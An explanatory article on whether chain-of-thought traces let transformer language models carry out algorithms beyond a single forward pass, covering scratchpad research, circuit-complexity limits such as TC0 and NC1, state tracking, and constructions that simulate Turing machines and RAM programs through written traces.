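# Whether chain of thought lets language models execute algorithms that a single forward pass cannot

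## What it means for a language model to execute an algorithm

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text piece by piece. It can answer a question immediately, or it can first write out intermediate steps, which become part of its input. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought, or a trace, and an answer without them a direct answer. Large models often do far better with a trace on arithmetic, puzzles and the simulation of computer programs. One explanation is that the trace lets the model carry out an algorithm, a procedure that works for any input, which it cannot do in a direct answer. This explanation needs careful testing because a model can reach correct answers in several different ways.

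### From text to token

Essentially all current language models are transformers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how they work. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, such as words, parts of words and digits. The input layer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part scores how relevant the earlier positions are to each position, and adds a weighted sum of their contents to that position's vector. The feed-forward part then transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the final position to choose the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token.

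The number of layers does not depend on the input, so a sum of two-digit numbers goes through the same stack as a sum of two-hundred-digit numbers. The longer sum takes more total computation because it has more positions, but the network does the extra work in parallel. The longest chain of operations in which each needs the previous result does not get longer. Complexity theorists derive limits on what a single pass can compute from this fact.

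The model generates text autoregressively, which means it appends each new token to the text and runs the whole stack again, unchanged, on the longer text. If F(w) is the token that a pass produces from the text w, the text grows by the rule wᵢ₊₁ = wᵢ · F(wᵢ), where w₀ is the question and the dot means appending.

A model that computes 47 × 36 directly has to produce 1692 without writing down any intermediate results. If its tokens are single digits, it makes four forward passes, but the first has to produce the "1", which depends on the size of the whole product. The layers therefore have to do most of the computation before the model outputs anything. A model that writes a trace can instead write 47 × 6 = 282, 47 × 30 = 1410, and 282 + 1410 = 1692. Each line is a smaller problem than the original, and when the model reaches the addition, both partial products are already in the text, where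 attention can pick out their digits. The model has the same number of layers but makes about thirty passes instead of four, and it can write a longer trace for longer numbers.

### Where written steps came from

Researchers had trained models on worked solutions to word problems since at least 2017. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) suggested that transformers do badly on algorithmic tasks partly because they have to fit the whole task into one forward pass, through a fixed number of layers. It changed the task instead of the architecture, by having models write out the steps of a known algorithm in a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the scratchpad records 9 + 7 as a 6 with carry 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 as an 8 with carry 0, before giving the answer, 86.

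Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters to add numbers of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models with a scratchpad learned the task, while even the largest model without one did not. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, which were not in the training data, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, and those with one improved with size. But when the researchers trained a much larger model to predict the output of human-written Python programs, using only 374 training tasks, it got 10% right without a scratchpad and 5% with one.

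A few weeks later, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) got models to write steps without extra training by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. With this method, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model set a new record on a standard set of school word problems. The benefit appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

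Two of their control experiments bear on why it worked. In one, the prompt led the model to write a row of dots before the answer, which gives it extra passes but no content. In the other, the steps came after the answer. Both did about as well as ordinary prompting, so neither extra passes alone nor a reminder of relevant knowledge explains the gain. (These models had no training in making use of dots, so the result leaves open what such training might do.)

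Worked examples soon became unnecessary. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) records that the instruction "Let's think step by step" was enough to get a model to write a trace. From 2024, developers trained models to write long traces unprompted, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to answers that a checker accepts. OpenAI's o1 was the first widely known of these reasoning-trained models. They made written steps standard, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that most modern language models now use intermediate reasoning of this kind.

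### Algorithm and heuristic

A general algorithm is one finite procedure that gives the right answer for inputs of every size. Long multiplication is an example, because its instructions fit on a page and cover numbers of any length. A heuristic is a rule that gives right answers on some inputs because of a regularity that does not hold for all. For 47 × 36, one might notice that the answer ends in 2, because 7 × 6 does, and that it is somewhat below 50 × 36 = 1800. With a few more such clues and some memory of nearby products, one can reach 1692 without doing anything like long multiplication.

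"Every size" is an idealization, because a real model can hold only so much text. A laptop also has limited memory, but it can still multiply. Likewise, a model can execute an algorithm if its procedure doesn't break down before it runs out of space.

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, put the contrast in mathematical form. Let ℓ(x, θ) be 1 if a model with weights θ gets input x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Ordinary machine learning tries to make the average of ℓ small over inputs from some distribution μ:

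L(θ) = E over x from μ of ℓ(x, θ)

Exact learning, a notion from Dana Angluin's work of 1988, looks at the worst input instead:

L*(θ) = sup over all x of ℓ(x, θ)

A model that errs on one input in a million has an L of 0.000001 and an L* of 1. György and colleagues argue that AI developers should aim for the worst-case standard wherever rules fix the right answer. Ito, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization*, propose a milder standard that allows a small error rate. It requires accuracy above 1 − ε on test problems whose elements and operations all occurred in training. The strong version requires this for every legitimate way of dividing problems between training and test. This standard is closer to what an experimenter can measure, though the strong version, like the worst-case standard, covers more cases than anyone could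 run.

### Telling the two apart

High accuracy on small inputs does not show whether a model is executing an algorithm. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a large model could have memorized their products. Nye and colleagues note in a footnote that a transformer may be big enough to memorize the solution for all inputs up to a certain size. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and no network can store all their products. The informative experiments therefore measure how accuracy changes as the problem gets larger. Accuracy stays constant if the model runs an algorithm without error, drops sharply where the stored cases end if it has memorized answers, and usually falls more gradually if it relies on heuristics. But accuracy also falls when a model follows a sound algorithm and occasionally slips, so the curve alone rarely shows which method the model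 is using.

A stricter test is length generalization, which means giving correct answers on inputs longer than any in training. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) explains that longer sequences lie outside the range of the training data, so a network that handles them cannot just be interpolating between examples it has seen. Ito and colleagues distinguish between generalizing to numbers with more digits and generalizing to expressions with more numbers. The test works best when the experimenter controls the training data, because outsiders do not know how long the longest training example was for a commercial model trained on much of the internet.

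A network can succeed on very long inputs and still fail on unusual ones. In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015), Kaiser and Sutskever introduced the Neural GPU, a small network (not a language model) that applies the same layers more times when the input is longer. They reported that its binary multiplication generalized perfectly as far as they could test, to around 2,000 bits. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016), Price, Zaremba and Sutskever tried unusual inputs. Their trained networks correctly added more than 99% of long random numbers but failed when a carry had to travel through many positions. Random binary numbers produce a carry that runs for k positions with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so a run of twenty occurs about once in a million, and neither random training nor random testing will reveal the fault. One network that multiplied decimal numbers of up to 100 digits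 almost perfectly could get 2 × 2 right but fail when each 2 had a long row of zeros in front of it.

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) test their networks on random numbers and then on every pair of numbers made of one repeated digit. They stress that no finite set of tests can establish correctness on all inputs, so they extract an explicit table of rules from a trained network and prove that the table implements the algorithm. But their networks are tiny (one has 4,335 parameters) and have a special design that makes the extraction possible. The evidence that a large language model executes an algorithm still falls short of proof.

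Evidence about whether a model executes an algorithm can come from inside the network as well as from its answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =", which the model answers with a single token and therefore in a single forward pass. They replaced the activity of one component with its activity on an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities of the two answers shifted. If the swap changes the answer, the component helps cause it. By the team's measure, the components they found this way account for 96% of the model's performance on these prompts. Many of the important neurons in these components respond to simple patterns. For example, one raises the score of answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction falls in that range. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that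 the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or memorized answers.

That line can be drawn too sharply. A circuit can add two binary numbers in a few parallel steps by checking for all the carries at once. A carry arrives at a given position if both digits are 1 at some lower position and every position in between has at least one 1. The circuit tests each of these possibilities with a separate small group of gates, so someone who examined the gates one by one would find only local pattern detectors and no sign of an algorithm. But the carry condition is a short recipe that generates the right circuit for numbers of any length, and that recipe is an algorithm by any reasonable definition.

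So an algorithm may well consist of composed heuristics. They form an algorithm rather than a mere collection if some short description yields all the local rules for every input size. A neuron tuned to the range 150 to 180 does not look like part of such a scheme, though a single neuron is weak evidence. The objection also has a weakness, because any computation can be broken into simple rules if the list is long enough. Calling a network "made of heuristics" therefore excludes nothing until someone specifies how many there are and how they combine.

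### Expressible, learned, reliably executed

The claim that a model "can" run an algorithm may mean that the algorithm is expressible, i.e., that some setting of the network's weights computes it. Theorists prove this by constructing the weights by hand rather than by training. It may also mean that the algorithm is learned, i.e., that training on actual data produces such weights. Or it may mean that the model executes the algorithm reliably, performing every step correctly on the given input.

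A transformer that is able to express an algorithm may still not learn it. György and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on transformers that had the capacity to solve a family of simple reasoning problems. After training, the networks were perfect on new examples from the training distribution but fell to chance level on examples from a different one. Weights that solve the problems existed, but training found others that did just as well on the usual test, which draws its examples from the training distribution. Chain of thought may help with both expressing and learning an algorithm, which the theory treats separately. *Whirlwind Tour of Chain of Thought Literature Relevant to Automating Alignment Research* (sevdeawesome, 2024) lists results on how written steps widen what a transformer can compute, along with others on how they make a task easier to learn.

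A model that has learned an algorithm may still not execute it reliably. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces in which a 137-billion-parameter model had reached a wrong answer to a word problem. In 46% of them, the reasoning was correct except for a minor mistake, such as a calculation error or one missing step. They also read 50 traces with right answers and found two in which the model had reached the answer by luck. The samples are small and the model is old, but the results show why a final answer, right or wrong, is weak evidence about the steps that led to it. A scratchpad also grows with the computation and can become hard to use reliably over long sequences, according to the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026).

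The implications do hold in the other direction. If a trained model executes a procedure, then training found weights that implement it, so such weights exist. A proof that no weights can implement the procedure therefore shows that all three claims are false.

All of this assumes that the model carries out the steps itself. Many systems can also call a calculator or run code that the model has written. To find 47 × 36, such a system only has to write down the expression, and the calculator or the code does the multiplication. A trace stores intermediate results, but the network still has to compute each one, so a trace is not a tool in this sense. Choosing and stating the right procedure is a different ability from carrying it out. Nye and colleagues noted that language models did poorly at predicting a program's output, even when the program solved a task that the same models could solve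 by writing code. A reported score on multiplication or on a long puzzle is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the testers allowed tools.

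## What one forward pass can and cannot compute

Most results about the limits of a single forward pass come from translating a transformer, which has a fixed number of layers, into a Boolean circuit. Complexity theorists have long studied Boolean circuits of fixed depth.

### Circuits and their classes

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates that takes bits as input. Each gate computes one bit from the bits that feed into it. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that do not depend on each other's outputs can run at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes with unlimited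 parallel hardware.

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem with inputs of every size needs a family of circuits, one for each input length n. Theorists usually also require that a simple program can output the circuit for any given n. Without this condition, called uniformity, the circuit for each length could have the answers to an unsolvable problem built in.

Six classes of problems matter here. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of n.

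| Class | What solves its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | circuits of constant depth and polynomial size with AND, OR and NOT gates | adding two numbers |
| TC0 | the same, with majority gates as well | multiplying two numbers |
| NC1 | circuits of polynomial size whose depth grows like log n, with at most two inputs per gate | evaluating a formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) |
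| L | programs whose working memory grows like log n | finding out whether a path connects two points in a graph |
| NL | the same, but the program may guess, and one lucky series of guesses is enough for a "yes" | the same question when the links are one-way |
| P | programs whose running time is polynomial | evaluating an arbitrary circuit |

The circuit for addition in the previous section, which checks for all the carries at once, is an AC0 circuit. Each class contains the ones above it in the table:

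AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P

Only the first of these inclusions has been proved strict, because circuits of constant depth and polynomial size cannot compute majority without majority gates. As Kolaitis and Sengupta noted in August 2026, it is not even known whether TC0 equals P. Most theorists believe that the classes differ, and in particular that TC0 is smaller than NC1.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it by a simple procedure. If TC0 contained any NC1-complete problem, it would contain all of NC1.

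### Why a fixed stack of layers stays inside TC0

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that one forward pass of a transformer can only solve problems in TC0. They assumed that the number of layers is fixed and that every value in the network uses a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of input tokens. That is enough to write down a token's position in the input, which takes about 20 bits for a million tokens.

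The proof turns the network into a circuit, one layer at a time. It uses the fact that a small, shallow circuit can compute any function of very few bits, however complicated the function is. An input of c · log n bits has only 2^(c · log n) = n^c possible values. A circuit can have one AND gate to recognize each value, and an OR gate to combine those for which the output should be 1. Counting the NOT gates, the circuit has depth 3 and polynomial size.

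At a given position, a transformer layer then becomes the following sequence:

1. Compute the relevance score of every position the layer may attend to. Each score depends on two short vectors, so this takes depth 3, in parallel for all positions.
2. Add up the scores, so that they can be turned into shares. Call the depth of this sum D.
3. Multiply each position's content by its share, which takes depth 3.
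4. Add up the results, which takes depth D again.
5. Apply the feed-forward part, which takes depth 3.

One layer therefore has a circuit of depth 9 + 2D. Encoding the tokens and their positions takes another 3, so a network with d layers has a circuit of depth

3 + (9 + 2D) · d

The input length n does not appear in this formula. The circuit for a longer text has more gates but the same depth.

Steps 2 and 4 need majority gates, because D would not stay constant without them. If each position holds a 0 or a 1 and attention weights all positions equally, the result is the share of ones. Comparing that share with one half computes majority, which AC0 circuits cannot do. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer can compute only functions in AC0 if its numbers have a constant number of bits, or if attention always selects a single position.

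Relaxing the assumptions in the other direction changes little. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) shows that the limit still holds for standard attention when the numbers have polynomially many bits, so coarse rounding does not cause the limit. The 2022 proof already covers any way of scoring relevance that fits in the same small memory. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) finds that the network stays in TC0 even if its vectors get longer as the input grows or meaningless padding tokens are appended, as long as the growth is polynomial. The proof does require a fixed number of layers and a single pass, so it does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as the next section explains.

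Developers can train transformers on huge amounts of text because the computation runs in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any equally parallel architecture would probably have a limit similar to the transformer's, and they call this the parallelism tradeoff. They also mention that the limit might make learning easier, though they have no evidence for that.

### Five cups

The standard example of a problem that is probably outside TC0 resembles a shell game. One of five cups in a row hides a ball, someone repeatedly swaps two cups, and the task is to say where the ball ends up.

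The cups, labeled A to E, start in the order ABCDE. Swapping positions 1 and 2 gives BACDE, and then swapping positions 2 and 3 gives BCADE, with A in third place. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives ACBDE and then CABDE, with A in second place. So counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough to determine the final arrangement.

A player can track five cups through a series of swaps by remembering the current arrangement, one of only 120, and updating it after each swap. This takes little memory but as many sequential steps as there are swaps. A single forward pass receives the whole list of swaps at once and has to find the final arrangement in a fixed number of layers. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing permutations (rearrangements) of five objects is NC1-complete. A network limited to TC0 can therefore solve the problem for lists of every length only if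 TC0 equals NC1. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem as a model of state tracking, which means keeping an accurate record of a situation as it changes. Language models need state tracking to follow characters through a story, analyze chess moves or work out what a program does.

It may seem odd that a game with cups is as hard as evaluating any logical formula. Barrington's trick is to encode truth values as movements of the cups. "False" leaves every cup where it is, and "true" moves all five around in a cycle. Suppose one series of swaps performs the cycle α if x is true and does nothing if x is false. Another series does the same with a cycle β for y. Now perform the first series, then the second, then undo the first, then undo the second:

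α · β · α⁻¹ · β⁻¹

If x is false, only β and its reversal remain, and they cancel. If y is false, α and its reversal cancel in the same way. If both are true, the cups may end up in a new arrangement. For example, suppose α sends the cup in position 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1, and β sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. The combined effect is again a cycle of all five cups, sending 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1. The series therefore computes "x AND y" in the same code and can serve as part of a larger formula. For NOT, appending α⁻¹ turns "true" into no movement and "false" into a cycle. Each level of AND makes the series about four times as long, so a formula of depth log n becomes a list of roughly n² swaps, and anything that can follow the cups through that list can evaluate the formula.

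The trick fails with four cups or fewer. The order of the swaps still matters, but nesting the pattern a few times always returns every cup to its place. Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can then find the final arrangement. So a task can look sequential when it isn't, and a small change to a puzzle can move it from one class to another.

### Multiplication and reachability

Experiments on whether models execute algorithms often use multiplication and path-finding, and the theory treats them very differently.

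Most of the work in long multiplication can be done in parallel. Each digit of one number is multiplied by each digit of the other, and none of these small products depends on another. The n shifted rows must then be added, which a circuit with majority gates can do in constant depth because the gates can count the ones in a column in a single step. Chiang lists multiplication among the operations in TC0, along with division and the product of n numbers. The TC0 limit therefore does not rule out a direct answer to 47 × 36, or to a product of two 200-digit numbers. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with logarithmic precision can compute everything in TC0 if their vectors may grow polynomially with the input. So, at least for such networks, there are weights that multiply in one pass, and the failures of trained models at multiplication need another explanation.

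Reachability is the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point of a graph to another. It is complete for L when the links work in both directions and for NL when they are one-way. Both classes contain NC1, so a TC0 circuit for either version would make TC0 equal to NC1. If the two classes differ, as conjectured, no TC0 circuit can solve either version of reachability or the five-cups problem.

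Path length makes reachability hard. A circuit can check for a path of at most three links by testing every pair of intermediate points in parallel, which takes constant depth however large the graph is. The same method works for any fixed number of links, although each additional link makes the circuit much larger. It fails when path length can grow with the graph.

The P-complete problems are further up the list. Merrill and Sabharwal mention deciding whether a set of simple if-then rules is consistent, and whether a given context-free grammar (a set of rules for building strings) can produce a given string. A forward pass cannot solve these in general unless TC0 equals P. That would be much more surprising than TC0 being equal to NC1, so the claim that one pass cannot solve them is more certain than the same claim about the five cups.

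### What the conjecture carries

The claim that a forward pass cannot track five cups combines a proof that a transformer stays inside TC0 with a conjecture that TC0 doesn't contain the five-cups problem. Theorists are far from proving the conjecture, which would require showing that no polynomial number of gates is enough. For circuits of depth d, the best lower bounds cited in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) have the form n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires, for a constant c above 1. This is barely more than n, and the margin shrinks as the depth grows.

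The main evidence that TC0 ≠ NC1 is that nobody has found a suitable circuit in decades of trying. This is decent evidence, but widely trusted conjectures can turn out to be wrong. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logical puzzles take to solve (The News International, *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*). Hundreds of studies rely on it. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who formulated the hypothesis, are helping to organize an independent review of the proofs. Disproving this hypothesis wouldn't show that TC0 equals NC1. But if they were equal, sufficiently wide transformers could follow the cups in a single pass, and the theory would lose its central example.

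Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that training transformers could also provide evidence about which problems are in TC0. If a transformer trained on a problem thought to lie outside TC0 generalized perfectly to harder cases than it was trained on, this would be a hint that the problem is in TC0 after all.

### Long but bounded inputs

The second qualification matters more in practice. All these results concern inputs that grow without limit, while a real model has a maximum input length. For any fixed length, a large enough network could store every answer, so the useful question is how large the network has to be.

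A network can work out where five cups end up after a long list of swaps in a small number of rounds. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so the network can combine the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time. A list of 1,024 swaps becomes 512 rearrangements, then 256, and after ten rounds only one is left. There are 120 possible rearrangements, so combining two of them means looking up one of 14,400 entries in a table. Doubling the length of the list adds one round.

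Merrill and Sabharwal worked this out for actual transformer layers in their 2025 paper. Their result covers every regular language, meaning every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do by reading the input once from left to right. The five cups are such a task, with 120 states. A transformer with

4 · ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers is enough for n tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,024 tokens this comes to 45 layers. With 32 layers, as in some small language models, the formula covers 64 tokens, and with 80 layers it covers about 262,000. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.) These networks differ from one input length to the next. But the paper also constructs a looped transformer, which repeats the same eight layers once per round and adds nine at the end. This one has a single set of weights for inputs of every length,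 so it executes a general algorithm in the strict sense, at the price of a depth that grows with the input.

Graph reachability also needs only logarithmic depth. The method is to double the length of the known paths in each round. Let B₀(i, j) be true if i and j are the same point or a link leads from i to j. The network then computes

B₍ₗ₊₁₎(i, j) = true if, for some point k, both Bₗ(i, k) and Bₗ(k, j) are true

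After l rounds, Bₗ covers all paths of up to 2ˡ links. A model with 18 + 2 · ⌈log₂ n⌉ layers can therefore settle the question for a graph of n points, which means 32 layers are enough for 128 points. But the construction needs a padding token for every combination of i, k and j, which is n³ tokens, or about 2.1 million for 128 points. Some of its attention heads must also look at later positions, which is impossible in ordinary language models. With 80 layers, the model would be deep enough for graphs with 2.1 billion points, which the paper's introduction describes as practically unbounded, but it would need about 10²⁸ padding tokens.

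There is some evidence that training can find such solutions for the cups. Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements of five objects. (They used the 60 rearrangements that consist of an even number of swaps, which are just as hard.) For each network, they recorded the last position at which it was right at least 95% of the time. This length doubled with every 4.8 additional layers, close to the 4 that the theory predicts. Making the vectors longer helped much less. In networks with six layers, doubling the width added only about seven tokens to this length. The fit uses seven depths and four widths, with the best of several training runs for each, and the 95% threshold allows some errors.

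So the claim that a forward pass cannot track state should specify an input length. A deep network may well handle every list of swaps that a user is likely to type. If the conjecture holds, each fixed network fails beyond some length, but the theory does not give that length for any existing model. Even depth that grows logarithmically with input length is too little for the P-complete problems, unless every problem in P can be parallelized to an extreme degree, which most theorists doubt.

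### A bound without a conjecture

Chen and colleagues proved a limit that does not depend on any conjecture. Earlier proofs without conjectures covered only one layer. For example, *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) showed that a single layer cannot reliably compose two functions if the functions have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters.

The task of Chen and colleagues is a chain of L lookups. The prompt contains L tables, f₁ to f_L, and then a query w₁, ..., w_L. The model has to compute

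i₁ = f₁(w₁), i₂ = f₂(w₂, i₁), ..., i_L = f_L(w_L, i₍L₋₁₎)

and output the last value. Each lookup needs the result of the one before. Let H be the number of attention heads, d the length of the vectors each head works with, and p the number of bits per value. The theorem states that a transformer with L layers cannot solve the task if

H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

With one extra layer, L + 1 in total, a network whose size grows only as a power of log n can do it.

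The proof counts how much information can move through the network. It represents each part of the prompt by a player and each layer by a round of messages, whose length depends on H · d · p. Attention only looks backward, so the positions that hold a table receive nothing from the text after it. The prompt lists the tables in reverse order and puts the query at the end, so the network processes the last table without information about which entry it will need. The proof then shows that, after L rounds, two versions of this table still produce the same messages but require different answers, so the player who has to answer must get one of them wrong.

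The argument holds even if the feed-forward part computes an arbitrary function at each position, so the theorem is stronger than the TC0 result in this respect. But it requires that no position attends to later ones. If every position can attend to every other, about log L layers are enough for the same task. Chen and colleagues explain that proving a comparable bound for such networks would imply a breakthrough in circuit complexity, so the theorem avoids the open problems about TC0 without solving them.

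The bound is too weak to rule out any task a real model might face. For a network with 32 heads, 128 dimensions per head and 16-bit numbers, H · d · p = 65,536. With two layers, the exponent in the theorem is 1/256, so the theorem applies only to prompts of at least 65,536²⁵⁶ tokens, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Adding layers makes the required length even greater. The theorem does prove, without any unproven assumption, that a fixed number of layers limits how many dependent lookups a network of moderate width can perform in one pass. A single-layer transformer can do the same task easily if it may write down the result of each lookup before starting the next.

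## How a written trace supplies memory and repeated steps

A network with 32 layers can perform only a limited chain of dependent operations before it outputs a token. If the model reads that token back, the next pass starts from the result and has all 32 layers available again. With a trace of a thousand tokens, the same weights can carry out a chain up to about a thousand times as long.

### From the top layer back to the bottom

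Attention gives each position access to the internal vectors at earlier positions, so a model can pass on some intermediate results without writing them. But a layer can only use what the layers below it have computed. A result from layer 10 at one position becomes available to later positions from layer 11 on. Each dependent step therefore has to happen in a higher layer, and the chain ends at the top one. Only a written token can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) says the network gains an "effective depth" proportional to the length of the trace.

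A written trace carries little information per token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the vector the network used to choose it may contain thousands of numbers. A procedure works well in a trace if a few tokens can hold everything the next step needs.

The five-cups game from the previous section is such a procedure. The cups start in the order ABCDE. Suppose the swaps are 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 1–3, and the model writes the current order after each one:

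BACDE, BCADE, BCAED, ACBED

To write the first letter of the last group, the network has to find the current swap, which exchanges places 1 and 3, and then copy the third letter of the previous group, which is A. One layer can find the swap and a later layer can find the letter. The work is the same for the fourth swap as for the four-thousandth, so a fixed number of layers is enough. This trace has five letters per swap. If the task is only to track a ball under cup A, the model can write just the ball's place after each swap (2, 3, 3, 1), because the next place depends only on the current place and the next swap.

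### Simulating a Turing machine

The cups have only 120 possible arrangements, but most algorithms need memory that grows with the input. Theorists use the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, to show that a trace can supply this memory too. The machine has a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, a head that stands on one cell, and a finite table of rules. In each step, it looks up its current state and the symbol under the head in the table, which gives the symbol to write, the new state, and whether the head moves one cell left or right. For any computer program, some Turing machine computes the same result, though often more slowly.

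Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer can simulate t steps of any Turing machine by writing t tokens. Each token records the new state, the symbol that the machine has just written and the movement of the head. The trace doesn't contain a picture of the tape, so each pass has to work out the symbol under the head from the record:

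1. Add up all head movements so far, with +1 for right and −1 for left. The sum is the number of the current cell.
2. Find the most recent earlier step at which the head stood on that cell.
3. Read the symbol that the machine wrote there. If the head has never been there, the cell still has its original content.
4. Look up the state and the symbol in the table of rules, and output the token for the new step.

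For example, suppose the head starts on cell 0 and moves right, right and left. The moves sum to 1, so the head is now on cell 1. It was last there during the second step, and the token for that step holds the symbol now in the cell.

Attention computes averages rather than sums, which complicates the search for the earlier visit. If the head is on cell 4 after 10 moves, the average movement is 0.4. If it is on cell 4 again after 40 moves, the average is 0.1. The network has to recognize that both belong to the same cell. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalization, a standard component of transformers that rescales a vector to a fixed length. They apply it to the average together with 1/i, where i is the number of moves:

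φ(x/i, 1/i) = normalize(x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i)

Dividing all four numbers by i changes only the length of the vector, and the normalization removes this difference, so the result depends on the cell number x alone. For two cells x and y, the relevance score is then

φ(x) · φ(y) = (xy + 1) / √((x² + 1)(y² + 1))

which equals 1 if x = y and is smaller otherwise. Attention can therefore find earlier visits to the same cell by looking for the highest score.

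The margin can be tiny. For cells 3 and 4 the score is about 0.997, but for cells 1,000 and 1,001 it is only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ below 1. The proof assumes idealized attention, which gives all its weight to the positions with the highest score, however small the margin, and that the number of bits per value grows logarithmically with the total text length. Real networks use arithmetic with fixed and fairly low precision. Li, Liu and colleagues point out that the 16-bit format in the language model Llama 2 cannot represent the number 257, so the model cannot give exactly equal weight to 257 tokens.

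The simulation is still possible with coarse arithmetic. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a construction with ordinary attention and internal values that take only three levels. It also writes one token per machine step, but it does not average over all earlier tokens to find the position of the machine's head. Instead, the network's depth and width must grow logarithmically with the number of steps.

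### A memory with addresses

A practical algorithm can take many more steps on a Turing machine than on an ordinary computer, because the Turing machine's head has to travel along the tape, while an ordinary computer can jump directly to any entry of a list. Sorting n items takes on the order of n · log n steps on an ordinary computer, but provably at least on the order of n² / log n steps on a Turing machine with one tape. A transformer that sorts by simulating such a machine has to write a token for each step.

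Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, avoid this by simulating a Word RAM, the model of a computer that algorithms textbooks use to analyze running times. Its memory is a set of numbered cells, each holding a word of w bits, and one instruction can read or write any cell by its number, or address. The word length w grows like log(n + t) for an input of length n and a run of t instructions, so that every address fits in a word.

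In this construction, the trace is a log of every change to memory. Each write adds a block consisting of an address and a value. The model reads a cell by using attention to find the most recent block with that cell's address and retrieve its value. Memory cell 0 holds the number of the next instruction.

Consider a program of three instructions, with words of four bits:

| Instruction | Values the network reads | Blocks it writes |
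|---|---|---|
| 1. Put 3 into cell 1 | cell 0: 1 (preset) | cell 1: 3, cell 0: 2 |
| 2. Put cell 1 plus 2 into cell 2 | cell 0: 2, cell 1: 3 | cell 2: 5, cell 0: 3 |
| 3. Put cell 1 plus cell 2 into cell 1 | cell 0: 3, cell 1: 3, cell 2: 5 | cell 1: 8, cell 0: 4 |

The trace now has two blocks for cell 1, one with the value 3 and a later one with the value 8. An instruction that reads cell 1 will get 8, because the network uses the most recent matching block. This lets the network use the trace as overwritable memory without deleting or changing anything in it.

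A block consists of 11 tokens, which are a start marker, a separator, four address bits, another separator and four value bits. Each instruction writes two blocks and an end marker, or 23 tokens, so the whole program takes 69. The network computes the entire instruction in the pass that follows an end marker. In the other 22 passes, it only copies out the result, one token at a time, by attending to the vectors at the last end marker, where the finished result is stored. If the network recomputed the instruction in each pass, it might read the half-written block as an old value.

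In general, an instruction that writes K blocks costs

2Kw + 3K + 1

tokens. This applies to addition, subtraction, comparisons and similar operations. The network in this construction cannot multiply or divide two words in one pass, so it does long multiplication or division bit by bit, which takes about w rounds of such blocks. A program of t instructions therefore needs on the order of t · log(n + t) tokens without multiplication and division, and t · log²(n + t) with them. The first figure is the best possible up to a constant factor, because writing down a w-bit word with a fixed set of tokens always takes a number of tokens proportional to w.

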